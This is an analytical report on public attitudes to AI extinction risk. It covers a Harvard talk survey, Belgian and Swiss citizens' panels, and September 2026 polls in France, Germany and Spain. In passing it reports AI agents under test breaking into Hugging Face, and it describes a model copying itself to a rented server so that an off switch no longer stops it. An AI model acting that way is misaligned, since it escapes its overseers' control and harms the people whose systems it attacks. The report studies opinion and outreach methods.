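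Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate the risk of extinction or a similar loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think that extinction is unlikely.

In all, 129 people completed the first survey and 113 the second. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 who completed both, so the rise wasn't just the result of sceptics leaving early. But the comparison omits any sceptics who did leave, and the talk may have left them unmoved or irritated.

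The less people had known about the subject, the more their estimates rose:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The experts had presumably heard most of the arguments before, and two people are too few to show that such talks reassure experts. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone impressed by the talk may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

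The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two people. The number who strongly agreed rose from 65 to 76, so the talk mainly strengthened existing agreement on this question.

An organiser can't use these results to predict how the general public would respond. Harvard advertised the event mainly to its own academics and to a bookshop's mailing list, and the audience's starting estimate was ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The audience was unusual even for Harvard, where only about 40% of 273 undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the statement on global priorities.

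Attendees who knew little about the arguments were already worried, and arrived with risk estimates about as high as everyone else's. People who have never considered the danger might start near zero, and could then either change their minds more than this audience did or dismiss the idea.

### Six days in Brussels

Organisers of citizens' panels invite people who would not buy a ticket to a public talk. In early 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its foreign ministry asked 60 Belgians how AI should develop in Europe. The main record is the presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

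The organisers wrote to 16,200 people chosen at random, sending half of the letters to people in less favourable circumstances because poorer people volunteer less often. 1,170 people volunteered, and the organisers drew 60 of them by lot, balancing the group by region, language, age, sex and social background. Members received €320 each, as well as meals, childcare and, if they lived far away, a hotel room. All 60 came to the first session and only three dropped out. Thirty-five members spoke Dutch and 25 spoke French, and everyone could speak their own language throughout.

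The panel met for three weekends. On the first, members watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health, defence and the media, and questioned experts. On the second, they discussed themes they had chosen. On the third, experts commented on their draft and the members voted on the final text.

The organisers deliberately began without a briefing and left out how the technology works, because they wanted members to set the direction and considered their expertise to be "social and human, not technological". Petit and Oleart, who attended every session, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that this let others shape the members' first impressions. The demonstrations came before any structured explanation, and the suggested reading and viewing mixed books by Microsoft executives with *Black Mirror* and *Blade Runner 2049*. A panel on loss of control could hardly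 work this way, because members can't judge whether a model might escape from a test if nobody has told them how developers train and test it.

Petit and Oleart also criticise the choice of speakers. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups. When panel members turned out to be quite critical of AI, the organisers changed the line-up for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. Petit and Oleart could observe only the French-speaking working groups, but they heard similar arguments from the Dutch speakers when the whole panel met.

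### What the members recommended

The members approved nine key messages almost unanimously. They were surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes as a low risk, and wanted the EU to treat them as a high one. They asked for people to be involved throughout important decisions, such as medical diagnoses and loans, and to remain responsible for what machines do in war. They also wanted the EU to lead efforts to reach global agreements on AI. A few willing countries could start, as happened with landmines, and others could join later.

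Like PauseAI, the Belgian panel members want a global agreement, but theirs would cover ethics, climate impact and social justice, not limits on how capable AI systems may become. None of their nine messages deals with extinction or with a system that people can no longer stop. A member's poem in the introduction perhaps comes closest, comparing AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. The panel met two years before the incidents of summer 2026, so a new one might well choose different themes.

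Petit and Oleart accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", or using public participation to make existing policy look popular. They say the members' economic proposals mostly aimed to encourage private investment and keep taxes low, with little attention to the environment. But the text devotes one of its nine messages to AI's environmental footprint, suggests a robot tax and a universal basic income, and calls monopolies a danger to democracy. The choice of speakers probably influenced the members, but it didn't make them support everything the EU was doing.

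The members' first request was for better public information. They had noticed that AI was spreading fast while they and other citizens knew little about it. They suggested campaigns in places where people feel at home, such as community centres, youth clubs and retirement homes, and wanted information on paper as well as online. This would reach people whom the videos, newsletters and protests described so far are unlikely to reach.

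### How the members' views changed

The organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel. The table shows average scores from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
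| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The rise in trust is large, about five times the shift that extinction headlines produced on a scale of the same length in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. The organisers concluded that panels transform their members, but they had no comparison group. Members may also have wanted to give government staff a positive answer after enjoying three weekends as the government's guests.

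The score for employment also seems to conflict with the members' own text. An average of 1.5 means nearly everyone disagreed that AI threatens jobs, yet in their message on work the members listed unemployment and lost pay among the risks that the EU must prepare for. Perhaps they had come to think good policy would prevent the damage. No question tested what they had learned, so the scores can't show whether they became calmer because they understood AI better or because they had seen 15 demonstrations of useful products.

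The organisers could have formed a comparison group at almost no cost from the 1,110 volunteers who missed out on a place, largely by chance. Sending them the same questionnaire in February and April would have shown how much views changed without the panel. Organisers of a talk with more applicants than seats could do the same.

In 2023, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) worked with Meta to bring together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of discussions about AI chatbots. The lab also surveyed a comparison group of 1,108 people who took no part. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). These figures aren't adjusted for any change in the comparison group. Meta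 sells AI products. The participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether people could lose control of AI.

### Four days in Lausanne

A later panel in French-speaking Switzerland began with a lecture explaining AI, which the Belgian panel did not have. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents met over two weekends in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. On the first day Marcel Salathé, the centre's co-director, explained the history of AI, how it works, and how much data, computing power and energy it needs. Members also talked to two national politicians. By the end, the panel had agreed on 20 proposals.

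The centre had first surveyed 734 residents, from whom it later recruited the members. Of those surveyed, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. None of the panel's 20 proposals deals directly with loss of control. They include a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, a levy on companies whose AI destroys jobs, and a task force on cybercrime. Members raise loss of control only in the preamble, where they call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its power to make decisions by itself.

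The programme is a more likely explanation than the choice of members, though they weren't a perfect sample of those surveyed and may have been less worried to begin with. The sessions on the first weekend covered how AI works, Swiss independence in technology, data security and regulation. Members can't easily turn a vague worry into a proposal if no expert has discussed it with them. An organiser who wants a panel to consider loss of control has to put it on the agenda and include researchers who think the danger is exaggerated.

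As in Belgium, members came away with a more favourable view of AI, according to an exit survey that 39 of them completed. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They could judge how fairly the staff treated them, but were poorly placed to know what the lectures had left out. The centre also had an interest in the outcome, since one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient.

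### Lotteries, speakers and cost

Drawing lots reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people, and only 177, or about one in 40, said they were interested and free on all four days. In Belgium about one in 14 volunteered. The Swiss volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a university degree (49% against 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (7% against 11%). The organisers adjusted the lottery to correct for this, and 38% of the final members had degrees. They could not correct for traits they hadn't measured, such as curiosity about AI.

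Concern rose after the talk at Harvard, but worry fell in Belgium and views of AI improved in Switzerland. The choice of speakers could explain the difference. At Harvard, Soares argued for one conclusion, though Kestin challenged him, while the Belgian speakers mostly described benefits. A panel that spent four days with researchers who fear extinction might leave more worried than the Harvard audience did. This is a guess, because the events also differed in many other ways, including length, country and date.

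More time doesn't guarantee more understanding either. In the final session of a European panel on virtual worlds, which Petit and Oleart also observed, a participant was still asking what the metaverse was. After six days, the Belgian members admitted that they had not fully developed a view on AI and the economy, and one abstained on a message because he felt he had barely been able to join the debate.

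Panels are also expensive. At €320 each, the fees for 60 Belgian members would come to €19,200, and the organisers also had to pay for facilitators, interpreters, hotels and 16,200 letters. Each member's fee was more than 50 times the cost per seat of the Amsterdam debate with members of parliament, though it comes to less than €8 an hour if each of the six days had seven hours of work. Neither the Belgian nor the Swiss organisers have published a total cost. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, accepts that they are slow and hard to scale and need a lot of resources.

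### Reaching people who were not there

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to relying on panels because "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many" (quoted by Petit and Oleart). Her concern is democracy, but informing a few people is also hardly ever a way of informing many. The Belgian panel gave 60 people six days with the subject, in a country of more than 11 million. They will have told friends and relatives, but nobody has measured how many people they told or what they passed on.

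Supporters' argument that the press spreads the results mostly did not hold in Belgium. The organisers invited journalists every weekend, but very few came, and the members complained about this in their report. The coverage included a short notice in a specialist bulletin, Agence Europe's *beEU 2024 citizen panel to make recommendations on future of artificial intelligence* (2024), and an interview with one of the organisers by Democracy Technologies. Readers of either are likely to follow European politics or citizen participation already. The organisers also published videos on the presidency's channels and commissioned reports from content creators, but did not say how many people watched.

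Another answer is that panels advise governments, whose decisions affect everyone. In a statement published by Press Club Brussels, the presidency's coordinator, Hendrik Van De Velde, said that the nine messages would help shape the EU's strategy on AI. But EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so the members' request to reclassify deepfakes came too late. The members presented their results on 25 May 2024, only a month before the EU adopted its strategic agenda for the next five years. Petit and Oleart doubt that the organisers ever intended the messages to serve a specific policy, because the organisers had asked for broad "visions" and not recommendations.

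The best evidence that a citizens' panel can inform people who aren't on it comes from a Swiss popular vote on affordable housing. Before the vote, a panel wrote a short statement for voters. Researchers assigned some voters to read it, and those voters scored substantially higher on questions about the proposal. In a follow-up survey of 472 people about four weeks before the vote, 45% said they had used the statement to form an opinion, compared with 54% who had used the government's official pamphlet. However, voters had an obvious reason to read the statement because they were about to make a decision.

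A panel on AI extinction risk could write a similar statement if it were given a suitable question. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post from August 2026, suggests that assemblies are suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept. Sixty residents can't work out whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%, but after hearing researchers who disagree, they could explain the disagreement in two pages of plain Dutch and French and say what level of risk they would reject. Researchers could then give the statement to one randomly chosen group of Belgians and an expert's summary of the same length to another, and test how well both groups understood the dispute a month later. If the group that read the panel's statement did better, the cost of the panel would be easier to justify.

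## France, Germany and Spain in September 2026: opinion after a summer of AI incidents

In mid-September 2026, more than half of adults in France, Germany and Spain told pollsters that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Some had seen a video or article by a group that works on AI risk, but many more had only followed the news, which that summer included a break-in by AI agents and warnings from people who build them. The polls show opinion at the end of the summer fairly well, but using them to determine whether events or outreach produced it is much harder.

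### What people had heard

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on the 16th. At the end of the month, according to Clubic, more than 1,200 employees of the large American AI laboratories signed a letter calling for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

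People following the story in Europe heard both warnings about AI and dismissals of the danger. On 14 September President Trump called the extinction risk from AI a "hoax". The Romanian news site Digi24, in its version of Politico's article on the poll, adds that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and the former White House adviser David Sacks also played down the risk.

The contrast between events and outreach is partly artificial. The letter, the resignation and Amodei's appeal were attempts to change people's minds, made by insiders rather than charities. Only the break-in was an ordinary event, and even that needed explaining, which researchers such as Geiping helped German reporters to do. It makes more sense to compare the effect of the news as a whole with the effect of one organisation's work.

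### The Public First poll

Public First, a British polling company, surveyed more than 2,000 adults online in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Coxon had resigned a week earlier, so concern was probably near a peak and may have partly faded since.

Clubic gives the French results in the most detail. Of 2,094 respondents, 12.2% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 23.5% saw a significant risk and 26.6% a moderate one, so 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk. Only 6.3% saw no risk.

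Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian article on the poll, reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. Either Germany or Spain must therefore be at 55%, and the other between 55% and the French result.

A "moderate" risk has no fixed meaning. Someone who shared the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% might call the risk very low, because extinction probably won't happen, or significant, because everyone would die if it did. The answer given by the one in eight French adults who thought extinction almost certain is easier to interpret. They are far more pessimistic than most researchers, and an organisation that wants to inform the public should hope that their number falls.

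Public First also asked people whether developers should pause work on more advanced models to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, or continue because of the significant benefits. Respondents could also say they didn't know, according to *De forma sorprendente, España es bastante más pro-IA que los países*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka.

| Country | Pause | Continue | Don't know |
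|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 50.8% | 32.8% | 16% |
| France | 48.3% | 33.4% | 18% |
| United States | 48% | 30.6% | 22% |
| Spain | 46.8% | 39.8% | 13% |
| Germany | 45.1% | 39.3% | 16% |

About half of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause. Support was highest in Britain, at just over half, so Digi24 overstates it by writing that a majority there want one across all three. A campaigner who claims more than about half would be easy to rebut.

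The countries also differ less in their support for a pause than in their support for continuing. French and German support for a pause differs by three percentage points, which is barely more than chance could produce in samples of this size. Their support for continuing differs by six points, which is too much to put down to chance, and the gap between France and Spain is similar. The French were more likely than Germans or Spaniards to have no opinion, so some of the gap in support for continuing may come from people who are unsure rather than afraid.

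Someone who wants a pause may not be thinking of extinction. The question mentioned only "risks", and a translator who has lost half her clients to AI could choose the pause for that reason alone. She might equally hesitate to choose it, because the pollsters paired it with the claim that AI is good enough, and she might disagree.

### Sex, age and party

According to Clubic, French men and women differ most on international competition. Overall, 42.6% of respondents would accept France falling behind in exchange for safer and more responsible AI, while 40.2% would take risks to stay in the race. Half of the men (50.3%) would take those risks, compared with 31% of the women. In Britain and Canada, about 53% of all adults would accept their country falling behind, perhaps because fewer of them hope for a national champion like Mistral.

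Support for a pause varied modestly by party in France, from 55.8% among people who intended to vote for the left-wing New Popular Front to 50.6% for the centrist Ensemble and 48.4% for the far-right National Rally. All three figures are at least slightly above the national one, so people who favoured other parties or had no voting intention must have been less supportive. In the United States, 58% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 44% of Donald Trump's wanted a pause, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

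French organisers can still address voters of every party without taking sides, which American organisers may find harder. That could change quickly if a French party starts campaigning for or against the pause.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, interprets the poll results as a classic technology panic. He says that most people have heard frightening stories about AI but have not felt its benefits, and he expects their fear to ease as they gain experience with it. In every country polled except Spain, at least a third of adults rarely or never use AI.

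The results fit his explanation only in part. Spaniards use AI more than other Europeans and were the most willing to continue developing it. Europa Press' *Allianz Pulse 2026 sobre IA* (2026), a press release from the insurer Allianz, reports that 55% of Spaniards use it every week. But Germans were almost as willing, though at least a third of them rarely or never use AI. In France, only 4.8% of people aged 18 to 24 never use AI, yet 55.3% of that age group wanted a pause, more than in any other. Familiarity may make people less afraid of AI in general but more aware of how fast it is improving.

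### Sincere warning or marketing

Public First asked whether employees of AI laboratories who warn that AI could kill everyone really believe it or are saying it to promote their products. In France, 49.2% thought they were sincere, 25.4% suspected marketing, and the remaining quarter had no view. More people chose sincerity than marketing in all six countries. In the United States, Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing.

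The suspicion has some basis, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and investors may notice only the power. Digi24 quotes Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish-American AI company Legora, as saying that much of the talk is marketing that exaggerates what the systems can do. Someone could also share Mistral's suspicion that American companies want rules that hurt their competitors and still think the danger is real.

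The two answers can also both be true, since an employee can be frightened while the company's press office uses that fear. But marketing is a poor explanation for a resignation, because a researcher who leaves no longer has a product to promote. Sincere people can be wrong, so the 49.2% should not be counted as believing that AI will kill everyone.

Of people aged 25 to 34, 34.2% suspected marketing. Many of them watch the kind of channel that CeSIA advises, so a French creator who builds a video around Anthropic's warnings will probably lose part of the audience. Warnings from researchers with no shares in an AI company, preferably French ones, might work better. The creator could also raise the objection and answer it, which takes less than a minute.

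### Two German polls in the same week

While Public First was collecting its answers, YouGov asked Germans a different question about a pause. Of 2,161 eligible voters questioned between 11 and 14 September, 64% supported a temporary halt to developing especially powerful AI, 20% opposed one and 17% didn't know, according to the Protestant news agency epd (*Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung*, 2026).

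That is 19 points more than the 45.1% in the Public First poll, and six times the gap between France and Germany on the same question. German opinion can't have moved that far within a few days. YouGov asked about a pause "if experts have serious doubts that the risks can be adequately controlled", so respondents could agree without deciding whether such doubts are justified now. Public First offered the benefits of continuing as an alternative. The companies also drew their samples differently, but the wording more likely explains most of the difference.

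The conditional pause YouGov asked about had majority support in every group it reported, from 61% among voters for the far-right AfD to 72% among Greens. More men than women opposed it (24% to 16%). Older Germans tended to be more favourable, whereas in France the youngest people were keenest on a pause.

For a third German poll, Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, had 1,006 people aged 16 and over interviewed by telephone in the week of 5 October, as the news agency dts reports in *Umfrage* (2026). Bitkom announced the results on 10 November in *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026). Almost half of respondents feared that AI could wipe out humanity, but a majority still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk.

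etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) gives the figures by age. The fear of extinction was shared by 61% of people aged 65 and over and by 34% of those under 30. Across all ages, 49% felt it, and 56% thought AI more of an opportunity. At least one German in twenty must therefore hold both views, and probably far more do. An outreach project that treats enthusiasts and worriers as two separate audiences will misjudge these people.

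Bitkom also found 92% support for an emergency off switch in all AI systems. Polls rarely find this much agreement, but the proposal is easy to agree with, and the question doesn't address the difficulty that an off switch works only on a system that is still where its operators think it is. A model that had copied itself to a rented server, as Geiping described in August, would keep running. People who want the switch may never have heard of this problem, so a German organiser could usefully start by explaining it.

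American polls from the same weeks vary just as much depending on the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though people worried much more about others using AI to do harm. The Associated Press reports in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. Some of the 48% who chose a pause in Public First's poll might have preferred a slowdown if it had been an option.

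### Opinion before July

Concern about AI was already widespread before the break-in. In a June 2026 survey for the Hauts-de-France region, the polling company Elabe found that 54% of French people saw AI as a threat. According to the French technology site KultureGeek, 46% wanted strong regulation even if it slowed innovation, and only 10% thought no regulation was necessary for now. Manual workers were less likely than managers to call AI an opportunity (37% compared with 59%).

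Among people aged 18 to 24, 73% told Elabe that AI was mainly an opportunity. Three months later a majority of the same age group told Public First that they wanted a pause. They may have changed their minds over the summer, but a young person could also hold both views without contradiction, like the Germans who fear extinction and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

Spanish opinion also varies by poll. In May, Sigma Dos interviewed 1,200 people for *Forbes España*, and 56.9% of them, including 67% of young people, saw AI more as a threat than as a tool for protection. The survey, described in Europa Press' *Casi un 57% de los españoles percibe la IA*, dealt partly with data security and cyberdefence, which may have made respondents think of hackers. Xataka calls Spain "pro-AI" in comparison with other countries, but within Spain more people wanted a pause than wanted to continue.

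An older poll dealt more directly with loss of control. Between 21 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, Ifop asked 1,911 French people whether machines or AIs would one day be so advanced that they end up governing humans. Phonandroid's *IA : les français pensent que les machines domineront le monde un jour* reports that 35% agreed, and that 51% were worried about AI. The share who agreed ranged from 26% among people under 30 to 42% among those in their fifties.

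The broadest international survey ended shortly before the incidents. The insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos interviewed 24,000 adults in 19 countries between 14 May and 24 June 2026. Respondents picked the five most serious of twenty risks for the next five to ten years, and AI and big data rose from seventh place to second. L'ADN, a French magazine, advises caution because AXA changed both the panel and the list of risks. If it had merged or dropped two risks that used to rank above AI, for example, AI would have climbed two places even if nobody had become more worried about it. The ranking is also global, and in Europe geopolitical instability came second.

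People who chose AI mostly cited everyday harms. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that 34% of them pointed to human rights, bias and the misuse of data, and 30% to jobs. The third reason was that nobody can explain an AI system's decisions. AI's rise in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that concern about extinction grew. The rise came before most people had heard of AI agents attacking anyone, and it may reflect either growing public worry about AI or AXA's new method.

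Public First had found something similar in an earlier poll. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including France and Germany, ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. In 2025, majorities in all seven EU countries that YouGov surveyed, including France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, already thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging development.

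### Why these polls don't form a trend

Someone looking for a trend could choose almost any result from these polls:

| Date | Place | Statement or choice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Countries in AXA's survey | Researchers need to halt work on AI | 70% |
| Winter 2023–24 | France | Machines will end up governing people | 35% |
| May 2026 | Spain | AI is more a threat than a tool for protection | 56.9% |
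| June 2026 | France | AI is a threat | 54% |
| 11–14 September 2026 | Germany | Pause if experts have serious doubts about control | 64% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Germany | Pause, because AI is good enough | 45.1% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | France | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 62.3% |
| October 2026 | Germany | Fear that AI could wipe out humanity | 49% |

The September figures for France cannot be soundly compared with Ifop's earlier poll. Belief in a catastrophe seems to have nearly doubled, from 35% to 62.3%, or to have barely changed if only the 35.7% of French adults who called the risk significant or near certain in September are counted. But Ifop asked people whether they agreed with a statement about being governed by machines, while respondents in September chose a level of risk that machines would destroy them.

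In the first row, AXA's public respondents in 2023 were much more willing to halt research than any of the September samples were to pause development. This could support the claim that people have lost interest in stopping AI, but different countries, different question wording and three years of using chatbots could each explain the gap.

Repeating the same question avoids this problem. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares answers to one Ipsos question between 2022 and 2025. The share who agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. This suggests growing optimism, but the data stop before 2026 and the question doesn't cover extinction.

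### The American series

The Existential Risk Observatory's US surveys are still the best repeated measure of awareness of AI extinction risk. The share of respondents who named AI unprompted rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026.

In the Public First poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. The 34% figure measures unprompted awareness and the 63% figure measures prompted concern, so the gap doesn't mean that concern doubled between the two surveys. Public First's respondents could also call the danger moderate without comparing it to anything.

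People answer differently when they choose from a list of causes. In the Western countries covered by a separate YouGov survey, between 9% and 16% picked AI or robots as one of the three likeliest causes of extinction, while between 53% and 65% picked nuclear war. Because AI was on the list, respondents didn't have to think of it themselves, but they did have to weigh it against other causes. An organiser who wants to know whether a message has worked should therefore use the same question format each time.

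The Observatory thinks that awareness is now rising faster, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's launch. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. With 300 people in each round, the latest rise of ten points has a margin of error of about seven, so the true rise could be anywhere from about three to seventeen points. Awareness had already grown by nine points between April 2024 and December 2025, or almost half a point a month. At that pace it would have grown by another four points by September 2026 even without any incidents, which is within that range.

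When the December figure came out, Otto Barten thought a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. The September polls don't contradict him, because none of them measured support for that kind of regulation separately. The American polling series can't be used to infer European opinion either. Americans had more coverage in their own language of companies based in their own country, and opinion in France, Germany or Spain may have changed earlier, later or hardly at all. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from the United States and Britain, warns against generalising its findings to other regions.

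### France and Germany

French adults were more worried than Germans, but Ego's video on AI, which passed 4 million views in France, reached too few people to explain the difference. If it reached about 1.9 million people there, that is roughly 3.5% of adults. If all of them had gone from seeing little risk to seeing a moderate one, the national figure would have risen by 3.5 points. If one viewer in ten had changed their answer, which is more realistic, it would have risen by about a third of a point.

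French results also resemble those in Britain, Canada and the United States, so the results that need explaining may be those from Germany and Spain. Germans get less of their news from social media than people in most countries do, and Spaniards use AI more. German organisations did outreach too, including a statement signed by 152 professors.

General pessimism could account for much of the French result. In AXA's survey, France was the only country where a majority (51%) thought their generation lived less well than their parents', and 72% expected younger generations to live less well than they do. People who expect most things to get worse may choose the gloomier answer about AI too. A pollster could check this by asking about several unrelated dangers on the same scale. If the French also rate a pandemic or an asteroid as riskier than Germans do, their answers about AI are weak evidence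 of a specific concern about AI.

Above all, no one knows how large the gap was a year earlier. If Public First had asked the same question in September 2025 and the gap had widened since, French organisers would at least have something to investigate.

### Data that could separate the causes

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has begun a repeated survey of the kind Europe lacks. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how about 1,300 Americans answered the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it serves as a baseline from just before the summer's news. A third round would show how much opinion changed afterwards. French, German and Spanish researchers could do the same by asking a few questions every three months, and should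 put the open question first, before the survey mentions AI.

YouGov's German survey may show whether Amodei's appeal affected opinion. YouGov began interviews on 11 September, the day before he published it, and finished on the 14th. If it spread them evenly over the four days, it could compare about 540 people who answered on the first day with 1,080 who answered on the last two, which would be enough to detect an effect of more than about five points. People who answer on the first day may differ from those who answer later, so YouGov would need to check that the groups were similar in age, party and interest in the news.

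Pollsters could also ask people what they have come across, such as the break-in, the employees' letter, a protest or a particular video. Including an invented incident would help identify respondents who claim to have heard of everything. But people who already worry about AI notice more stories about it, so a link between exposure and concern wouldn't prove that the stories caused the concern.

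To measure the effect of outreach itself, organisers need to control who receives it. CeSIA could pay to promote a video in half of France's départements, chosen at random, and survey people in all of them before and after. National news would reach both halves equally, so any extra change where the video was promoted would come from the video. The weakness of this method is that few people in those départements may watch it. If only 3.5% do and one in ten of those changes their answer, researchers would have to interview around 300,000 people in each half to detect the difference.

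A randomised experiment within a survey panel would be far cheaper. A thousand people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of six or seven points, and organisers could then estimate the national effect from the number of real viewers. Running the same test in a quiet month and again just after an incident would also show whether an explanation has a larger effect when the news has given people a reason to want one.
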